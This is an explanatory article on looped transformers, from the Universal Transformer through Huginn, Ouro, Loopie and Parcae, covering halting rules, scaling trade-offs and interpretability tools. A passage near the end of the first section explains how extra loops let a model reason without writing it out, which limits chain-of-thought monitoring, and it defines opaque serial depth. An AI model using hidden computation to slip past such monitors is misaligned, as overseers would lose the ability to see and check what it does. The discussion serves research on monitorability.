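# Universal Transformers and adaptive computation time: variable computation per token and what it means for interpretability

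## How a transformer spends computation on a token

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In a standard transformer, every token passes once through a fixed stack of layers. In a looped transformer, a family that goes back to the Universal Transformer, tokens pass through the same group of layers several times, and in some versions the number of passes differs from token to token. Such a model can do more computation on a token without generating extra tokens. This helps with hard problems, but it also makes it harder to tell how the model reached its answer.

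### One pass through the stack

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model first splits the text into tokens, which need not match whole words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside language models, reports that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The embedding is the token's first hidden state, and the rest of the computation is a series of updates to it.

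Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$ as $x_i^l$, with $x_i^0$ for the embedding. Each layer updates the state in two steps:

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^l = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

The first step, attention, brings in information from other positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each hidden state. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at all positions up to $i$, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. A causal mask excludes later positions, so the state at "is" can draw on "Colosseum" but not on "city". Each layer runs many of these attention computations, called heads, in parallel. The second step, the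 feed-forward network (FFN), processes each position separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Both steps add their result to the existing state instead of overwriting it, which is why researchers often call the sequence of states at one position the residual stream.

After the last layer, $L$, comes the readout. It multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

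$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(x_n^L W_U)$$

At the end of the Colosseum prompt, a competent model puts most of the probability on "Rome". The readout applies at every position, so the model also makes predictions after "The" and "is", but text generation uses only the last prediction. The system picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

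The causal mask prevents a new token from altering hidden states at earlier positions, so the earlier keys and values don't change. The system stores them in the KV cache (for "key" and "value") to avoid recomputing the whole prompt each time. On the next run, it computes only the new token's states, which attend to the stored entries, and then adds the new token's keys and values to the cache.

Through the cache, later tokens can use what the model computed at earlier ones. But in the equations above, layer $l$ reads only states from layer $l-1$, and this restriction matters a good deal for reasoning. If a result first appears in the output of layer 25 at one token, later tokens can use it from layer 26 upward, but not at layer 10. The model can pass information from the top of the stack back to the bottom only through the token it emits, which enters the next run as a fresh embedding.

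### The same number of steps for every token

In a model with 32 layers, the last token of "The Colosseum is in the city of" gets 32 layer steps before the readout. The last token of "The sum of the first forty prime numbers is" also gets 32, and so does the comma after "Dear Anna". Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, regard this as a basic mismatch. Current models spend nearly the same computation on every token, they argue, although most of the tokens in a piece of written reasoning are there for fluency and a few require difficult planning. (The cost is only nearly equal because attention over a long text takes more arithmetic than attention over a short one. The number of steps in sequence does not change.)

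A model runs short of sequential steps when each part of a problem depends on the part before it. A longer prompt adds positions that the model processes in parallel, but no layers. Meaningless extra tokens have the same limitation. Hao and colleagues cite research on filler such as rows of dots, which suits problems that split into parallel parts but does not extend what a model can express in the way written reasoning does. The dots are fixed in advance, so they carry no information from the top layer back to the bottom.

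The usual remedy is a chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate reasoning as text before its answer. If the model writes that the first three primes add up to 10, the token "10" becomes input to the first layer, and the next pass through the 32 layers can start from it. Fifty written tokens allow up to 50 × 32 = 1,600 layer steps in sequence.

However, the model can pass only a single token back to the bottom layer at each step. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng et al., 2025) puts a token at about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers at 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as much. These figures are storage capacities and don't measure how much of the hidden state a model uses. The comparison also leaves out the KV cache, which gives the upper layers access to much of the earlier computation.

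### More loops, fewer layers, more text

Besides having the model write more tokens, a designer can add computation by having it loop. A looped model applies a shared block, a group of layers whose weights it reuses, several times to the hidden state at a position before the readout. Each pass through the block is a loop, the number of passes is the loop count, and the total number of layer applications a token goes through is its effective depth. A shared block of 8 layers with a loop count of 4 gives an effective depth of 32. Raising the loop count to 10 increases the effective depth to 80 without adding weights or text. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes looped transformers in these terms, as a way to separate the depth of a computation from the number of parameters.

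Looping alone does not match computation to a token's difficulty. If every token loops four times, even the comma after "Dear Anna" gets 32 steps. The model also needs a way to give some tokens less computation than others. This can be a halting rule, which determines when a token stops looping, or a router, a small learned component that selects tokens for further computation while the rest skip it. Neither requires a shared block, so a token can also leave an ordinary 32-layer stack after layer 20.

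A single model can combine all of these, and the length of its written reasoning is then a poor measure of how much it has computed. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which each written token summarises $L$ consecutive steps (here $L$ is a number of steps, not the last layer). The model emits only every $L$-th state as a token and keeps the others in its recurrent state. With $L = 10$, a computation of a thousand steps produces a hundred written tokens.

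### Loops and continuous thoughts

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model carries out in hidden states and does not write as text. Zhu and colleagues express the difference from chain of thought by leaving out one operation. With $S_t$ for the stored context (in a standard transformer, the KV cache), written reasoning follows

$$y_{t+1} = \text{Decode}(\text{Transform}(x_t, S_t))$$

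and latent reasoning follows

$$z_{t+1} = \text{Transform}(z_t, S_t)$$

where $y$ is a token and $z$ a vector that never has to become one.

An ordinary transformer can also do a little multi-step reasoning within a single pass. To complete "The capital of the country where the Colosseum stands is", a model might identify Italy in its middle layers and Rome in later ones. The number of layers limits how many such steps it can take in one pass. Hao and colleagues point out that earlier researchers mostly used "latent reasoning" to mean this sort of hidden computation.

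Looping raises that limit. Hao and colleagues raise it differently, with a method they call Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". After the question, the model enters a latent mode. It runs a position through the full stack, takes the final hidden state $h$, and feeds that vector straight back in as the embedding of the next position, with no token chosen in between. If latent mode lasts from position $i$ to position $j$, the sequence of inputs looks like this:

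$$e(x_1), \ldots, e(x_i),\; h_i, h_{i+1}, \ldots, h_{j-1},\; e(x_j), \ldots$$

where $e(x)$ is the ordinary embedding of a token. A special marker opens the latent stretch and another closes it. The designers can place the closing marker after a fixed number of thoughts or train a classifier to decide when the model has had enough, which is a halting rule by another name. Training goes in stages. The model starts with fully written reasoning, and at each stage the trainers replace one more of the written steps, from the beginning, with a set number of continuous thoughts.

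Loops and continuous thoughts both add steps that aren't written out as text. A loop repeats only the shared block at one position, so the sequence stays the same length. A continuous thought adds a position to the sequence, goes through the entire stack and leaves its own keys and values in the cache, so later tokens can attend to it as they would to a word. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) calls such vectors "latent tokens", and the model conditions on them through the KV cache.

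Zhu and colleagues divide latent methods into vertical recurrence, which refines the states at one time step by running them through layers again, and horizontal recurrence, which carries a state along the sequence. They class methods with explicit hidden-state feedback as vertical, along with loops, even though a continuous thought uses up a position. A model labeled "vertical" may therefore either loop through its layers at one position or use additional positions.

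### Where a computation happens, and how to look

Researchers usually locate a computation in a model by position and layer, and sometimes by attention head. In a looped transformer, they must also specify the loop, because the third layer of a shared block produces one hidden state in loop 1 and another in loop 4 from the same weights. Editing those weights changes every loop, whereas overwriting a hidden state intervenes at only one. If tokens stop after different numbers of loops, some positions have more hidden states to inspect than others.

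The simplest tool for inspecting a state is the logit lens, which applies the readout early. The researcher multiplies an intermediate state $x_i^l$, instead of the final $x_i^L$, by $W_U$ and looks at which tokens rank highest. Ferrando and colleagues describe the result as the prediction the model would make if it skipped the later layers. The result is an approximation. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never show up as a high-ranking token.

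A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some piece of information in hidden states, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, and then test on held-out examples. High accuracy is evidence that the hidden states contain the information, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that it is not evidence that the model uses it. The probe may even have learned the task by itself, so careful researchers compare it with a control probe trained on randomised data.

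Researchers use activation patching to find out what a model uses. They replace an internal state with one from another run and see how the output changes. In one example, Lincroft and colleagues save the layer 20 state at the token "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, then use it to overwrite a layer 20 state in a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the saved state, but the patch changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". Someone using only the lens might have thought the state was about the country.

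The direction of the patch matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish inserting a clean state into a corrupted run, which tests whether the state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, from inserting a corrupted state into a clean run, which tests whether the clean state is necessary. If a behaviour needs components A and B together, restoring either one alone achieves nothing, while corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so a researcher who tried only the first kind of patch would miss both. A patch also traces only the difference between the two prompts. Using "The Louvre is in" as the source locates where the model handles the landmark, while using an Italian sentence about the Colosseum locates where it handles the language. In a looped model with a halting rule, if the source token stopped after two loops and the target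 token ran for six, there is no source state to copy into loops 3 to 6.

All of these tools need access to hidden states. A chain of thought is much easier to inspect because an overseer can read it. Monitorability is how well the overseer can tell from that text what the model is doing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) frames it as whether a monitor can use the chain of thought to determine if a model is taking dangerous actions, and measures two parts of it: legibility, whether a human can follow the text, and coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning that the output needed. Faithfulness, whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, is a separate property. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers often conflate the two, and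 that access to a readable trace establishes neither. A monitor's usefulness also depends on more than its accuracy. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the example of a monitor that raises many false alarms but can still be useful if the model can easily try again.

Extra loops most directly affect which dangerous actions can be caught by reading a model's text. Reading can catch an action reliably only if the action takes reasoning that the model has to write out. A standard transformer that needs more sequential steps than it has layers must write some of them down, or fail. Extra loops let a model take more steps between written tokens, so fewer tasks force it to write out its reasoning. Opaque serial depth measures the longest stretch of reasoning a model can do without writing any of it down.

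## Applying one block many times

The extra depth a model gains from looping depends on how its designers build and train the shared block, and on how much repeated computation their resources allow.

### The Universal Transformer

In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) introduced the first looped transformer, replacing the stack of distinct layers with a single layer that runs $T$ times. They noted that standard transformers failed at tasks as simple as copying a string when the test strings were longer than the training strings. They suspected the cause was the fixed stack, which does little to encourage a model to learn a procedure it can repeat. Recurrent neural networks also repeat one update rule, but they apply it item by item along the sequence, which makes them slow to train. The Universal Transformer repeats its rule over depth instead, so every position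 updates in parallel.

Let $H^t$ be the matrix of hidden states after loop $t$, with one row per position, and let $H^0$ hold the embeddings. Each loop computes

$$A^t = \text{LayerNorm}\big((H^{t-1} + P^t) + \text{Attention}(H^{t-1} + P^t)\big)$$

$$H^t = \text{LayerNorm}\big(A^t + \text{Transition}(A^t)\big)$$

LayerNorm rescales each hidden state to a standard size. The transition is a feed-forward network in some experiments and a convolution, which also mixes neighbouring positions, in others. Attention and transition carry no index $t$ because their weights are the same on every loop. The only thing that changes from loop to loop, apart from the states themselves, is $P^t$, a fixed matrix that marks each state with its position $i$ and the current loop $t$:

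$$P^t_{i,2j} = \sin\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2j/d}}\right) + \sin\left(\frac{t}{10000^{2j/d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the width of the hidden state, $2j$ indexes its even-numbered entries, and the odd-numbered entries use cosines. The full model has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, and both loop. When $T$ is fixed, the model amounts to an ordinary transformer whose layers all share one set of weights. Dehghani and colleagues also built a version that uses adaptive computation time (ACT) to set the number of loops separately for each position.

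These are some of their 2018 results for models without ACT:

| Task | Measure | Standard transformer | Universal Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying digits (trained on length 40, tested on 400) | characters correct | 53% | 91% |
| Reversing digits (same lengths) | characters correct | 13% | 96% |
| Adding integers (same lengths) | characters correct | 7% | 34% |
| Predicting the output of short programs | whole answers correct | 29% | 63% |
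| bAbI, 20 kinds of question about short stories, learned jointly | error | 22.1% | 0.47% |
| LAMBADA, guessing the last word of a passage | perplexity (lower is better) | 7,321 | 319 |
| English–German translation (WMT 2014) | BLEU (higher is better) | 28.0 | 28.9 |

Some of these gaps look bigger than they are. On the long strings, the Universal Transformer got only 35% of the copies and 2% of the sums entirely right, while an earlier recurrent model, the Neural GPU, had reached 100% on all three tasks with a special training curriculum. The standard transformer overfitted bAbI at every size and setting Dehghani and colleagues tried, so it was a weak baseline there. LAMBADA's passages were chosen so that the last word is guessable only from the wider context. On a control set without that filter, the two models' perplexities were 142 and 131. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally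 likely words a model is choosing between. The translation result matters most for later work because translation was a large practical task, and the gain there was under one point of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. Both models had the same number of parameters in that comparison, but the Universal Transformer did more arithmetic because it used its parameters several times.

### Fewer parameters, the same arithmetic

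Engineers measure the cost of running a model in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A common estimate is two FLOPs per parameter per token for running a model and six for training it, but this assumes that the model uses each parameter once. In a looped model, the cost of a forward pass is about

$$F = 2\,(N_{\text{once}} + r\,N_{\text{rec}})$$

where $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number of parameters in the shared block, $r$ is the loop count and $N_{\text{once}}$ covers everything outside the block. One layer looped 24 times therefore stores a twenty-fourth of the layer weights of a 24-layer model and costs as much to run. A designer who wants to keep the full parameter count as well has to make the layer much larger, and then pays for that larger layer 24 times.

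This trade-off did not suit developers who were competing to train bigger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, recount that researchers kept sharing weights in translation models and in ALBERT, a compact language model, but lost interest as models grew. They attribute the revival partly to a wish to reduce models' memory use and partly to interest in latent reasoning, since a model with few parameters can still take many steps.

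The same arithmetic applies to every claim that a small looped model matches a large ordinary one. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that the fair comparison is with an unlooped model trained with the same compute. A 2.6-billion-parameter model that loops four times should be compared with an unlooped model of about 10.4 billion parameters.

### Opening layers, a looped core and closing layers

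Many newer models loop only the middle of the network. The first few layers, often called the prelude, run once and turn the tokens into a representation for the core, which is the shared block. A few closing layers, the coda, then prepare the core's final state for the readout. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) bases this layout on studies of ordinary transformers, where the first and last layers behave distinctively but the middle ones are similar enough to swap around. If the middle layers already do similar work, sharing their weights should hurt performance less.

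Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters. For an input $x$ and loop count $r$ it computes

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \ldots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

where $P$, $R$ and $C$ are the opening layers, the core and the closing layers. Two features distinguish this from simply running the middle layers again. The core starts from a random state $s_0$, and it receives the opening layers' output $e$ on every loop, a practice called input injection. An adapter matrix at the entrance to the core takes $s_{i-1}$ and $e$ side by side, a vector of twice the normal width, and maps the pair back to normal width. Simply adding the two worked as well in small models, but not at scale.

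Geiping and colleagues justify input injection by analogy with gradient descent, which minimizes a function by taking repeated small steps downhill. To fit a line to data this way, one can start from any line, but each step has to use the data again. If the procedure used the data only at the start, the result would depend on the starting line. With the input present on every loop, the core can learn to settle on the same final state from any random start, a property they call path independence. They left out the Universal Transformer's loop markers to preserve this property. When they included information about the current loop, path independence suffered and the models could not run for more loops than they had in training.

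Huginn has two opening layers, four looped layers and two closing layers, so at 32 loops its effective depth is

$$2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$$

layer applications from eight layers of weights. The computation grows in the same way. The core holds about 1.5 billion parameters, the opening and closing layers another 1.5 billion and the embedding table 0.5 billion. At 32 loops, $1.5 \times 32 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 50$, so the model does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model, which is also the figure Geiping and colleagues give. (Gao and colleagues set the fair opponent at 112 billion parameters, but they multiply all 3.5 billion by 32, as if the whole model looped.)

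During training, the loop count was random. If $\bar{r}$ is the target average, 32 in Huginn's case, each draw takes two steps:

$$\tau \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\log \bar{r} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2,\ \sigma\right), \qquad r \sim \text{Poisson}(e^\tau) + 1, \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Most draws of the loop count fall below the average, and a few are much larger. Because the count is random, the model has to produce usable states at many depths, which lets a user choose the loop count at run time.

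Training with many loops also takes a lot of memory, because the training procedure works backwards through the computation to adjust the weights and needs the intermediate states of every step it revisits. Geiping and colleagues went back through only the last eight loops, however many the model had run. The opening layers still learned from every example, since their output enters each of those eight loops. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, they put the training compute close to that of a 32-billion-parameter model, presumably below 50 billion because of this shortcut. Huginn trained on about 800 billion tokens, few by industrial standards, and scored about as well as OLMo-7B, an open model from early 2024 with twice the parameters. Running more loops after training raised its scores, mostly on reasoning tasks.

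### When the loop goes wrong

Small test versions of Huginn trained well under almost any settings. At full size, the first two runs failed.

In the first run, Geiping and colleagues found that the hidden states at different positions had become almost identical, because attention mixed them a little more in each loop. They then changed the normalisation, the scaling of the embeddings and the adapter. The second run looked healthy, but its perplexity was the same after 32 loops as after one. The core had learned early on to ignore the state from the previous loop, so each loop repeated the same work. A third run succeeded with a learning rate a tenth of the original and a "sandwich" arrangement that normalises the state before and after each attention and feed-forward step. The second failure is easy to miss, because such a model still works as a language model and its nominal effective depth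 is still 132.

Other looped models fail more visibly, with hidden states that grow until training breaks down. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trace this to the point where the old state and the input enter the core. They write one loop as

$$h_{t+1} = \bar{A}h_t + \bar{B}e + \bar{R}(h_t, e)$$

where $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$ are matrices that weight the old state and the input, and $\bar{R}$ stands for all the attention and feed-forward computation. If one ignores $\bar{R}$, what remains is a linear system of a kind that engineers have long understood. Each loop multiplies the state by $\bar{A}$ again, so everything depends on the spectral radius $\rho(\bar{A})$, the absolute size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue. With an eigenvalue of 1.1, the part of the state it governs would grow about 21-fold over 32 loops. With 0.9, it would shrink to about 3% of its starting size,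 while fresh input kept arriving through $\bar{B}$.

Adding the input to the state, as some looped models do, sets $\bar{A}$ to the identity matrix, with a spectral radius of exactly 1, on the edge of stability. Huginn's learned adapter puts no limit on it at all. Parcae makes $\bar{A}$ a diagonal matrix and computes its entries as

$$\bar{A} = \exp(\Delta A), \qquad A = \text{Diag}(-\exp(a))$$

where $a$ is a learned vector and $\Delta$ a learned step size. Since $A$ is always negative, every entry of $\bar{A}$ lies between 0 and 1 whatever values training finds for $a$.

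The linear picture leaves out most of what a transformer does, so it cannot guarantee stability by itself, but experiments support it fairly well. The spectral radius of the learned $\bar{A}$ was 1 or more in the runs that diverged and stayed below 1 in those that converged. Of five learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.001, Parcae trained successfully at all five, a looped model with extra normalisation only at the two lowest, and a plain looped model only at the lowest.

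To separate the effects of each change, Prairie and colleagues converted a 140-million-parameter transformer into a looped model, which diverged during training. Constraining $\bar{A}$ was enough to make it train, with a loss (the average prediction error) of 2.97 after eight loops. The loss after one loop was 8.99, too high to be useful. Training had used one random loop count for each small batch of text, and when they drew a separate count for every sequence, the loss after one loop fell to 3.38. A model with a halting rule needs this second change as much as the first, because it cannot stop early if its early states are no good. In larger runs, the loss also jumped suddenly late in training, and normalising the input $e$ fixed this.

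Others have tried to keep the state stable by limiting how much each loop can change it. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) combines LayerScale, which multiplies each layer's update by a learned factor that starts small, with a gate biased towards passing the old state through unchanged. Training can still be unstable. *LoopMTP* (2026), a looped model also trained to predict several tokens ahead, reports that perplexity keeps improving with more loops, but some of its averages cover only two training runs because a third diverged.

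### From 32 loops to two

Later developers trained on far more data and looped much less.

| Model | Parameters | What repeats | Loop count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (February 2025) | 3.5 billion | four middle layers | 32 on average in training |
| Ouro (2025) | 1.4 and 2.6 billion | the whole stack | 4 |
| Loopie (July 2026) | 6 and 20 billion (0.6 and 2 billion active) | each layer in turn | 2 |
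| Nanbeige4.2-3B (July 2026) | 3 billion | the whole stack | 2 |

Ouro, from the Chinese company ByteDance and a group of universities, has no separate opening and closing layers. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the whole stack, its output after $t$ loops is

$$F^{(t)} = \text{readout} \circ \underbrace{\mathcal{M} \circ \cdots \circ \mathcal{M}}_{t \text{ times}} \circ \text{embedding}$$

and each loop hands its result directly to the next without a fresh injection of the input. The training differs from Huginn's too. Ouro makes a prediction after every loop, and its training loss combines the errors of all of them, weighted by a learned exit gate that can stop the model early. The readout therefore learns to interpret the state after each loop, whereas Huginn's closing layers see only the state at the end. Ouro trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. Zhu, Wang and colleagues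 report that the two models match ordinary ones of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. By the arithmetic above, four loops of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters cost about as much per token as 5.6 and 10.4 billion, so the achievement is a saving in memory and not in computation.

Loopie is the largest of the four. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its feed-forward steps contain many alternative networks and each token goes through only a few of them. The 20-billion-parameter version uses 2 billion parameters for each token. Loopie also loops in an unusual order, repeating each layer before moving to the next, so each layer is its own shared block. With three layers applied twice each, the order would be 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 in Loopie and 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 in a model like Ouro.

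Gao and colleagues give several reasons for this order. If a 48-layer model runs twice through the whole stack, its third layer has to serve as both the 3rd and the 51st step, where it may receive very different hidden states. If each layer repeats immediately, its two steps are similar. This order also makes the model easier to spread over many processors, since a token's state never has to travel from the last processor back to the first. In their 6-billion-parameter version, looping the whole stack did slightly better at first, but layer-by-layer looping overtook it after about 1.2 trillion training tokens. Because Loopie repeats each layer immediately, it has no complete "first loop" whose result an interpretability researcher could compare with the second. The researcher can instead compare the states before and after each layer's repeat.

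Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small Chinese model for agentic tasks, passes the hidden states through its full stack of layers twice. Its developers compared training the looped model from scratch with converting an ordinary model that was already trained, and chose to train from scratch. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that two passes gave the best trade-off its developers found, keeping about 75% of a standard transformer's "token efficiency" while significantly increasing capacity.

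### What one more loop is worth

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) measured how much repeating a block is worth relative to giving each step its own weights, for a fixed amount of training compute. Their models all had an effective depth of 20, with two opening layers, two closing layers and 16 layer applications in between. The 16 came from 16 separate layers, 8 layers looped twice, 4 looped four times or 2 looped eight times. At equal width, the four designs use nearly the same compute per token but differ in their number of parameters.

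To 116 such training runs they fitted the formula

$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Without the factor $r^\varphi$, this is the standard scaling law, in which loss falls as parameters and data grow. The exponent $\varphi$ measures how much looping a block helps compared with adding separate blocks. If $\varphi = 1$, a block looped four times is as good as four separate blocks, while if $\varphi = 0$, the three extra loops don't reduce the loss at all.

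The fit gave $\varphi = 0.46$, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Since $4^{0.46} \approx 1.9$, a block looped four times performs like about 1.9 separate blocks but takes as much compute to run as four. In the paper's example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops performs like an unlooped one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an unlooped one with a billion. When trained with equal compute, the looped models did worse than the unlooped ones at every budget, by 0.03 to 0.06 nats (the unit of loss) with two loops and by 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. A single comparison at four loops and about 20 times the largest of those budgets found a gap of the same size as in the smaller runs, so the disadvantage did not shrink with scale within the range tested.

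That number is specific to one training recipe. When Schwethelm and colleagues replaced the simple injection layer with hyperconnections, which carry two parallel streams of hidden states between loops and mix them, $\varphi$ rose to 0.65. When they cut the backward pass to the last half of the loops, a shortcut similar to Huginn's, it fell to 0.38. The shortcut still lowered the loss, because it saved about 30% of the training compute and so allowed the model to be trained on more text. Someone looking only at the loss would have concluded that the loops had improved, when each was contributing less.

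This evidence also leaves open how looping affects reasoning. Loss is an average over all tokens, many of which don't need a long chain of steps. Looping did less harm on tests of factual knowledge and reading than it did to overall loss. On mathematical word problems and simple reasoning tasks, the differences between the designs were too small to distinguish from chance at these model sizes. However, an earlier paper, *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), found that looped models beat a 24-layer, billion-parameter model of the same effective depth on basic reasoning tasks, with a fraction of its parameters. An extra loop may well help less than a new layer with predicting text, but more with some kinds of reasoning.

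Prairie and colleagues reach a result more favourable to looping, but they consider a different case, in which the number of parameters is fixed, perhaps because the model must fit on a phone. Extra compute can then go towards more loops or more training text. For models of 140 and 370 million parameters, the best choice was to increase both, with the ideal average loop count growing roughly as compute to the power 0.40 and the ideal amount of text as compute to the power 0.78. With ten times the compute, the best choice would then be about 2.5 times the loops and six times the text. Looping did not help on CORE, a collection of standard benchmarks, at the smallest amounts of compute tested, but at the largest it raised the score from 15.0 to 16.2 for the smaller model and from 18.1 to 20.1 for the larger.

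Looping has a bigger advantage when parameters and data are held equal and compute is free to rise. Parcae with 770 million parameters and eight loops scored 25.1 on CORE, close to the 25.5 of an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters. These results are consistent with $\varphi = 0.46$. Looping is a good choice when memory is scarce and a worse one when a developer could use the same compute to run new layers.

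### Why large models loop so little

Loopie's developers claim that looping layers let them train a better model than an unlooped design. They started with an unlooped design of 48 layers and 3 billion active parameters, then halved the number of stored layers and ran each one twice. This kept the amount of arithmetic the same but needed about half as much memory for intermediate states during training, so each processor could handle twice as much text at a time and training ran faster. They used the time saved to train a bigger model, with 27 wider layers, each run twice. When both models were trained on the same 800 billion tokens, Loopie's average score on eight benchmarks passed the unlooped model's after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead.

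Gao and colleagues use "compute-matched" to mean that the two models took the same time per training step, but they estimate that Loopie did about 1.42 times as much arithmetic in its layers. Time is the right measure for a company paying for processors by the hour, but matching it does not show that a loop is as useful as a new layer at equal arithmetic. The extra arithmetic remains when the finished model generates text, where the memory saved in training no longer helps. Loopie also outperformed unlooped models in four smaller pairings, in which the unlooped models had 0.15 to 1 billion parameters.

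Even so, they stopped at two loops. They compared small models looped $N$ times with models that had $N$ times as many layers, and looping helped most at $N = 2$. The experiment was rough, since the models had only 0.25 billion active parameters and, at $N = 2$, the model with more layers used substantially more compute. But the result fits the scaling law. With $\varphi = 0.46$, the second loop adds the capacity of about 0.38 blocks and the eighth about 0.15, while each takes as much compute as running a full block.

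Small experiments in *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gave similar results for models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. At equal training compute, looping a few early-middle layers a moderate number of times worked best, and looping too many layers, or the wrong ones, could do worse than not looping. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) also keeps the loop count at two, but it loops most of the network. Its deepest test models have 4 opening, 28 looped and 4 closing layers, and match the effective depth of a 64-layer transformer with 56% of the layer parameters.

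More loops also make a model slower to answer, because each loop has to wait for the one before. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that the KV cache grows too, because standard software stores separate keys and values for every layer on every loop. Eight layers looped four times fill as much of the cache as 32 ordinary layers. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, ran into this problem on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, where the second pass effectively doubled the peak memory that attention needed. Even after he fixed five software bugs, the model could not handle agentic tasks until he made it process long prompts in smaller pieces. Cache growth can be limited, however. Geiping and colleagues let Huginn keep entries for only four loops and overwrite the oldest, and its score on a conversation benchmark did not fall.

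Nor can a developer save money by training with two loops and running the model with 32. Prairie and colleagues found that the loss at $T$ loops follows

$$L(T) = L_\infty + Z e^{-zT}$$

which falls quickly and then levels off at $L_\infty$ (with $Z$ and $z$ fitted constants). In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, it levelled off near the average loop count used in training. Earlier researchers had seen small networks keep improving well past their training depth on artificial puzzles, but these language models did not. A developer who wants the benefit of many loops has to pay for them during training, on every token, including the easy ones. Gao and colleagues allow that higher counts could make sense where a model adapts its computation to the input.

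A model that loops twice need not be much deeper than an ordinary one. The 20-billion-parameter Loopie applies $27 \times 2 = 54$ layers to each token, six more than the unlooped model it was compared with and far fewer than Huginn's 132. Knowing that a model loops therefore tells us little about how much reasoning it could do between written tokens, which depends on its effective depth and on whether the later loops compute anything useful.

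## Learning when to stop

A halting rule determines when a token stops looping, without access to the correct answer. Some models use a small trained component to make this decision, while others stop when another loop no longer changes much. The rule also affects how much researchers can learn about the model, because it determines which hidden states produce the answer and what evidence of the stopping decision they can examine.

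### Adaptive computation time

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced the method that the Universal Transformer later adopted. The method lets a recurrent network update its state several times before moving on to the next item in the sequence. In a looped transformer, each of these updates is a loop.

Let $s_n$ be the state after step $n$. A halting unit with its own weights $w$ and bias $b$ turns the state into a halting value between 0 and 1:

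$$\lambda_n = \sigma(w \cdot s_n + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into that range. The network adds up the halting values and stops at the first step $N$ where the total reaches $1 - \varepsilon$:

$$N = \min\Big\{n' : \sum_{n=1}^{n'} \lambda_n \ge 1 - \varepsilon\Big\}$$

Graves set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01. Without this small allowance, every input would need at least two steps, since a sigmoid never quite reaches 1.

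The halting values also serve as weights. Each step before the last keeps its own halting value, and the last step gets the remainder $R$, which brings the sum to exactly 1:

$$R = 1 - \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \lambda_n, \qquad s = \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \lambda_n s_n + R\, s_N$$

The network passes on the weighted average $s$, not the last state, and it averages its outputs in the same way. With no limit on the number of steps, a network tends to keep going for as long as it can, so Graves added a ponder cost of $N + R$ per item to the training loss $\mathcal{L}$, multiplied by a time penalty $\tau$:

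$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \mathcal{L} + \tau \sum_{\text{items}} (N + R)$$

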